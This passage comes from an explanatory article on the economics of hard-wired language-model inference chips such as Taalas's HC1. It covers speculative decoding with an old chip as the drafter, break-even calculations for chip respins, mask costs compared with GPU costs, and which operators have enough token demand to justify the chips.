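New facts are easier to supply. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, but a retrieval system can search up-to-date documents and put the relevant passages in the prompt. The model can also use tools. When a customer asks about a delivery, for example, the model writes a request to the company's order database, and software runs it and adds the result to the prompt. Neither method requires changing the chip. Morris (2025), in *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*, prefers to store new information in a model's weights, which on HC1 would mean in an adapter. For facts that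 change every day, such as stock levels, a database is still better, because updating it requires no retraining.

Retrieved passages take up context, and ten passages of 300 tokens would use more than a third of HC1's maximum. For long documents, a commenter in an online discussion started by dust42 suggested splitting the text and having the model process each piece separately. HC1 is fast enough to make dozens of short requests practical. This could work well for finding every date in a contract, but less well for noticing that a clause on page 3 contradicts one on page 90.

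### Using an old chip to draft for a newer model

Another commenter in the same discussion proposed using Taalas's chips for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and a larger model checks them. The old chip would be the drafter, and a newer model on a GPU would be the checker. They would work as follows:

1. The drafter writes several tokens, say eight.
2. The GPU runs the newer model on all eight at once. It can do this in parallel, as in prefill, because it already has the guesses.
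3. Software goes through the guesses in order. If the drafter gave a token probability q and the newer model gives it p, the software accepts it with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining guesses and takes a replacement from the newer model. It draws this from the tokens the newer model rated more likely than the drafter did, in proportion to the difference. If it accepts all eight, it takes a ninth token from the newer model.

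This procedure produces tokens with exactly the same probabilities as the newer model working alone, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't make the answer worse. The old chip could therefore stay useful after its own answers were no longer good enough for users. The operator could also change the model on the GPU without replacing the old chip, which isn't possible when the GPU and the old chip split prefill and decode.

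The gain depends on how often the newer model accepts the drafter's guesses. If it accepts each guess with probability a, and the drafter makes k guesses per round, a round produces (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a) tokens on average. Suppose the GPU takes 20 milliseconds to produce one token unaided. HC1 can write eight guesses in about half a millisecond, and communication might take another half millisecond. On a lightly loaded GPU, checking the guesses takes hardly any longer than producing one token, so a round lasts about 21 milliseconds. On a GPU busy with many users, the arithmetic circuits have little spare capacity, and checking might take 50 milliseconds.

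| Chance that each guess is accepted | Tokens per round | Tokens per second, lightly loaded GPU | Tokens per second, busy GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.1 | 292 | 120 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 152 | 63 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 95 | 39 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 60 | 25 |

Even a poor drafter speeds up the lightly loaded GPU a little. On the busy GPU, drafting at 50% acceptance is slower than the 50 tokens a second the GPU would generate alone, because it spends most of its checking on guesses that the software discards. An operator could draft fewer tokens at busy times, or none. The timings are illustrative, and Nvidia advises developers to measure acceptance on realistic prompts and to account for the overhead of drafting.

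Some participants in the discussion doubted that an old Llama could draft for an unrelated model. One claimed that only a rounded copy of the same model would work. That is wrong, since developers often pair a small model with a larger one from the same family. It is better if the two models share a vocabulary. Otherwise, software has to translate between two ways of dividing text into tokens, which adds work and can make the guesses less useful. A newer model with a different style would also reject more guesses. The owner could try to improve agreement by training an adapter for the old chip on the newer model's answers.

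Memory would limit how many users an old chip could serve. Writing eight guesses every 21 milliseconds means producing about 380 tokens a second for each user, and HC1 is fast enough to do that for about 45 users at a time. But the drafter needs a cache for every conversation, and 45 users would share cache space for at most 8,500 tokens, or fewer than 190 each. The operator could serve fewer people, or give the drafter only the most recent text, which would probably lower the acceptance rate.

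The old chip would also have to compete with drafters designed for the newer model. *Adaptive speculative decoding*, by Doubleword, which sells AI inference, explains that recent drafters use the larger model's internal results to improve their guesses and are small enough to run on the same GPU as that model. Apple reported up to 3.5 tokens per step with its drafter, ReDrafter. With eight guesses a round, an old HC1 would need an acceptance rate of about 73% to match that.

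## When the savings cover early replacement

An owner who wants abilities that an adapter can't supply eventually has to buy new chips. By then, the old chips need to have saved enough to cover their own price and their share of the one-off cost of putting the model on silicon. Whether an owner meets the analysts' "high-volume" condition depends on this calculation.

### The break-even volume

Let N be the one-off cost of a new model, g the cost of a million tokens on a GPU, and f the cost of a million tokens on the fixed-model chip. Every million tokens moved from the GPU to the chip saves g − f, so the savings repay N after Q million tokens, where

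Q = N / (g − f)

Suppose N is $10 million, g is $0.05 and f is $0.01. Each million tokens saves four cents, so Q is 250 trillion tokens. One HC1 running continuously at 17,000 tokens a second produces about 536 billion tokens a year, so reaching Q within a year would take about 470 chips.

The value of g is realistic. *ChipBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write chip designs, reports that Llama 3.1 8B used about 55,000 tokens for $0.003, or roughly $0.05 per million tokens. An online service charged that price, so its own cost may have been lower. The other two values are guesses, because Taalas has published neither the price of its chips nor the cost of a respin.

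*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) gives a formula that can be used to break down f. It divides a machine's price by its hours of use, adds the cost of an hour's electricity, and divides the total by the tokens the machine produces in an hour. According to The Next Platform, a server with ten HC1 cards draws 2,500 watts, or 250 per card. At the paper's electricity price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, each card uses about $440 of electricity a year, which adds less than a tenth of a cent per million tokens. Nearly all of f is therefore the purchase price. An f of $0.01 corresponds to a chip that costs about $5,000, including its share of the server, and runs at full load for one year.

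In these calculations, the chip's total output is 17,000 tokens a second, although Taalas gives that figure as the speed for one user. If different layers can work on different users' tokens at the same time, the total could be higher and f could be lower.

### How service life and load change the answer

An owner who drops the model after six months spreads the same $5,000 over half as many tokens, which nearly doubles f. A chip that sits idle half the time also spreads that cost over half as many tokens. The table keeps N at $10 million and g at $0.05, and assumes that an idle chip uses as much electricity as a busy one.

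| Service life | f at full load | Chips needed, full load | Chips needed, half load | Chips needed, quarter load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.038 | 6,300 | never pays | never pays |
| 6 months | $0.019 | 1,200 | 6,700 | never pays |
| 1 year | $0.010 | 470 | 1,300 | 7,900 |
| 2 years | $0.005 | 210 | 480 | 1,300 |

"Never pays" means that each chip costs more than the GPU time it replaces, so buying more chips only adds to the loss.

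Bajic's three-month threshold is only just possible on these figures. In three months at full load, a chip replaces about $6,700 of GPU work. Even if the respin were free, the chip would lose money if it cost more than about $6,600 installed, or if it cost $5,000 and ran at less than about 76% of capacity. For very short service lives, the cost of the chip therefore matters more than the cost of the design process.

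Each replacement requires paying for a new design and a new set of chips. Suppose an operator keeps 1,000 chips fully loaded for three years, doing work that would cost $80 million on GPUs. With one model throughout, the fixed-model chips cost about $16 million, including electricity. Replacing them every year raises the total to $46 million, which is still $34 million less than using GPUs. Replacing them every six months raises it to $91 million, which is more than the GPUs would cost. At half load, the GPU bill falls to $40 million, so even annual replacement loses money.

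If a respin cost $3 million instead of $10 million, replacing the chips every six months at full load would cost $49 million and pay off comfortably. Replacing them every quarter would cost $97 million and still lose money.

### What the same work costs on GPUs

Yuan and Long estimate that an H100 costs about $2.60 an hour, including electricity, over two years of continuous use. The AI Engineer slide listed a peak of 10,000 tokens a second for the H100 on a Llama model the same size as HC1's. At that rate, a million tokens cost about $0.07. This is close to the *ChipBench* figure, though a GPU should cost less per token if it runs a copy of the model rounded as heavily as HC1's.

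The same figures help to test XPU.pub's suggestion that a one-year life might be economical because one chip can replace several GPUs. A busy H100 produces more than half as many tokens as HC1, so in bulk work one HC1 replaces fewer than two GPUs. But each H100 in Yuan and Long's $350,000 eight-GPU server accounts for almost $44,000. If a fixed-model chip costs about $5,000, it could still be economical even if it is replaced after one year.

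GPUs also cost small operators far more per token than large ones. Yuan and Long calculate that DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, costs $21 per million tokens on a single eight-GPU server with 16 users and $0.26 on a 96-GPU cluster serving thousands of people. They are arguing for a rival inference chip from Skymizer, and their server looks especially expensive because they give each user 17 tokens a second. With 100 users at 6 tokens a second each, a million tokens would cost $9.41, still far more than on the cluster.

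Small operators may not be the best customers, even though they could save the most on each token. That eight-GPU server produces less than 9 billion tokens a year, so a small operator has very few tokens to save on. It can also rent the same model from a large provider, and g is then the provider's price.

A high g is easier to justify for buyers who need fast answers. *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs cost $1.41 to $5.92 per million tokens at that speed, which AMD's MI355X can't reach. If speed made GPU tokens ten times as expensive for a small model too, g would be $0.50, and 470 chips could break even in a year at a tenth of full load. In SemiAnalysis's test with long agent conversations, none of the GPUs with reported results reached 200 tokens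 a second, but such conversations wouldn't fit in HC1's memory.

### GPUs also lose value

A new GPU can make an old one look expensive within a few years. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.59 on the H100 and $0.082 on the newer GB200, both at 54 tokens a second per user. H100s have lost value even though they can run any model that fits on them.

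Falling GPU costs also hurt the owner of a fixed-model chip by reducing what the chip saves. If g fell from $0.05 to $0.02 in the second year, the owner would need about 320 fully loaded chips to break even over two years, instead of 210.

Unlike a Taalas chip, a GPU can switch to another model. SemiAnalysis' *Chip performance per dollar* includes results for the H100, which dates from 2022, on recent models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3. It has no H100 results for the larger Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an old GPU may not suit every new model, but its owner can choose from many others.

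Yuan and Long calculate that the server costs $21 an hour, assuming it has work for two years. If the owner had to scrap it along with its first model after one year, the cost would rise to $41 an hour.

Being able to resell a GPU also makes it easier to recover its cost before replacing it. If a company buys a GPU for $40,000 and sells it a year later for $25,000, it has to recover only $15,000 from the first year's use. These prices are illustrative, and newer GPUs could push the resale price much lower. The owner of a fixed-model chip could also sell it, but only to someone who still wanted that model, and other owners would probably be selling at the same time.

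A company that owns idle GPUs has the least reason to buy fixed-model chips. It has already paid for the hardware, and electricity is only about a twentieth of the hourly cost in Yuan and Long's example. Counting only electricity, g would fall from $0.05 to about $0.0025, well below the fixed-model chip's $0.01. Fixed-model chips make more sense for a company that would otherwise buy more GPUs, or that has other work for the ones it owns.

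### What a respin costs

The Register's article on the purchase, reposted by the sales-data company Autobound (2026), includes a warning that a respin is "not only expensive but time-consuming". Kharya responds that training a model costs a hundred times as much as ordering chips for it, but he gives no dollar amount. In *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*, SemiAnalysis estimates that a full set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. Taalas needs only two new masks per chip, so it should pay much less.

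The most detailed public estimate comes from *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025), which presents a design for a 16-chip system to run gpt-oss 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Nobody has manufactured the system, and its performance figures come from chip layouts and simulation.

Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid a straightforward version that would need more than 200 different sets of masks, at a cost of about $6 billion. In their design, each artificial neuron has 16 regions, one for each value of a four-bit weight, and metal wires carry every incoming number to the region for its weight. Each region adds up its numbers before multiplying the sum by that weight. For example, if the inputs 2, 5 and 1 all have a weight of 3, the circuit calculates 3 × (2 + 5 + 1) instead of doing three multiplications.

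The wires that encode the weights are in the upper metal layers, so the 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 masks. Liu and colleagues estimate a one-off cost of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later set of weights. Unlike HC1, their system has HBM, which stores whatever part of the KV cache doesn't fit on the chips.

They compare eight of these systems with 10,000 H100s over three years:

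| | Three-year cost |
|---|---|
| Hard-wired systems, same weights throughout | $186 million |
| Hard-wired systems, new weights each year | $275 million |
| 10,000 H100s | $530 million |

The eight systems also produce 4.44 times as many tokens as the GPUs. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that the hard-wired design delivers 8.57 times as much output per dollar, even with yearly updates.

That conclusion depends on an H100 producing only 45 tokens a second, which looks more like the speed for one user than the total for a busy GPU. Yuan and Long cite a cluster in which each H100 produces 2,787 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. At that rate, about 720 GPUs could match the eight hard-wired systems and would cost about $38 million over three years, a seventh as much as the hard-wired systems. With yearly updates, the two options cost the same if each H100 produces about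 390 tokens a second.

The hard-wired design could still cost less than GPUs if demand were higher, because almost all of its cost is one-off. It would need to serve at least 1.2 trillion tokens a day for three years to beat GPUs producing 2,787 tokens a second. The study is therefore better evidence about the cost of masks than about the savings.

Liu and colleagues' respin estimate includes $36.9 million for about 160 masks, or roughly $230,000 each. At that price, the two masks for a new model on HC1 would cost less than $500,000. Conversion, checking and testing would add to that, but $10 million is probably too high for a model that fits on one chip. Dividing the whole respin estimate by their 16 chips gives about $2.8 million per chip. Lowering N from $10 million to $3 million cuts the number of fully loaded chips needed to break even in a year from 470 to 140.

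Even a full set of masks adds little to the price of each chip if enough chips are made. Li estimates that a set for an older 28-nanometre process costs $2 million to $3 million, which adds $250 to the price of each chip in a run of 10,000 but only $2.50 in a run of a million.

### Models that need many chips

A large model is harder to build because each chip in the set needs its own masks, whereas identical GPUs can load different weights. At two masks per chip and $230,000 per mask, the masks would cost about $14 million for a 30-chip model and $23 million for a 50-chip one.

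By that estimate, Kharya's ratio works only for models that are very expensive to train. Training would have to cost $2.3 billion for a hundredth of that to cover the masks for a 50-chip set, and nothing would be left for the chips themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, according to Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. A hundredth of $100 million would pay for about four masks.

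The first version of a large model costs more still. Liu and colleagues give one-off costs for several models in their own design:

| Model | Weights | One-off cost, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | $38 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million |

The cost rises more slowly than model size because the chips share most of their masks. But the operator of a trillion-weight model would still have to recover twelve times as much as the operator of the 8-billion-weight model.

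Splitting a model across different chips also causes practical problems. ServeTheHome imagines a ten-chip model whose tenth chip comes back from the factory with a fault, so the other nine batches can't be used until the tenth is ready. If a chip failed after delivery, the owner would need a spare of exactly that type, so a 50-chip model would require 50 kinds of spare.

Taalas says a 30-chip system can run DeepSeek-R1 at 12,000 tokens a second per user, Zuhair reports in *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon*. Zuhair writes as if the system already exists, but the figure is probably a projection. Thirty HC1s would hold only 240 billion of the model's 671 billion weights, and The Next Platform reported in February that support for spreading a model over several cards would come later in the year.

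A set like this would have to serve many users at once, because a single token passes through the 30 chips in turn, leaving 29 of them idle at any moment. At $5,000 per chip and 12,000 tokens a second in total, the set would cost $0.43 per million tokens over a year, more than the $0.26 that Yuan and Long calculate for a large H100 cluster. If 30 users' tokens kept all the chips busy, the set would produce 360,000 tokens a second and the cost would fall to about $0.014 per million. The chips' memory would also have to hold all 30 users' caches.

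With the chips fully busy and a one-off cost of $20 million, the operator would need about seven sets to break even in a year against the H100 cluster. The number is higher against newer GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.10 per million output tokens on Nvidia's B300, at 45 tokens a second per user. Against that figure, the operator would need about 21 sets, or more than 600 chips.

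Even so, a set of fixed-model chips would be compact for its speed. A trillion-weight model would fit on 50 Taalas chips, while The Register estimates that Nvidia's system with Groq technology would need at least 2,000 Groq chips and a few dozen GPUs to run it.

### Who has enough demand

Hardly any company could justify a respin for its own use. At 10 million tokens a day, the voice system described earlier would take about 68,000 years to reach 250 trillion tokens. A company that processed a million 1,000-token letters every day would still need almost 700 years.

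If a company shared a run of 10,000 chips with other buyers, its part of the $10 million would fall to $1,000 per chip. A $5,000 chip used for one year would then have to process about 350 million tokens a day to beat a GPU, or about 190 million if the company kept it for two years. Some large companies may have that much work for one small model.

Cloud providers are more plausible buyers. MK1, whose software speeds up inference on AMD's GPUs, was serving more than 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That is at least 365 trillion a year. Futurum cites an AMD disclosure that monthly token consumption had passed 35 trillion, a similar rate, but doesn't specify whose consumption it was. At either rate, one model would need well over half the traffic to reach 250 trillion tokens in a year. With the cheaper $3 million respin, it would need about a fifth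 of the traffic.

A provider can reduce the risk by buying only enough chips to meet the constant part of demand. Suppose requests for a model vary between 200 billion tokens a day at quiet times and 600 billion at busy ones. About 136 chips could handle the lower amount at nearly full load, and GPUs could take the rest. Those 136 chips are almost the 140 needed to recover $3 million in a year. ServeTheHome cites OpenAI's gpt-oss models as an example of steady demand, because customers built their work around them and still use them even though newer models of similar size are better.

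The largest AI developers have the most traffic, but their leading models need many chips and change often. For these developers, a better candidate for a single-model chip may be a small model that does a routine job inside a popular product, such as sorting requests before a larger model answers them. The small model would receive a lot of traffic and fit on one chip, and the developer could keep it while replacing the larger model.

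The Next Platform's suggestion to order a few hundred thousand chips or more makes sense only for the largest models. At full load, 200,000 HC1s would generate almost 300 trillion tokens a day, about 250 times the rate in AMD's disclosure. The same number of chips, grouped in sets of fifty, would run 4,000 copies of a trillion-weight model, which a leading developer might be able to use.
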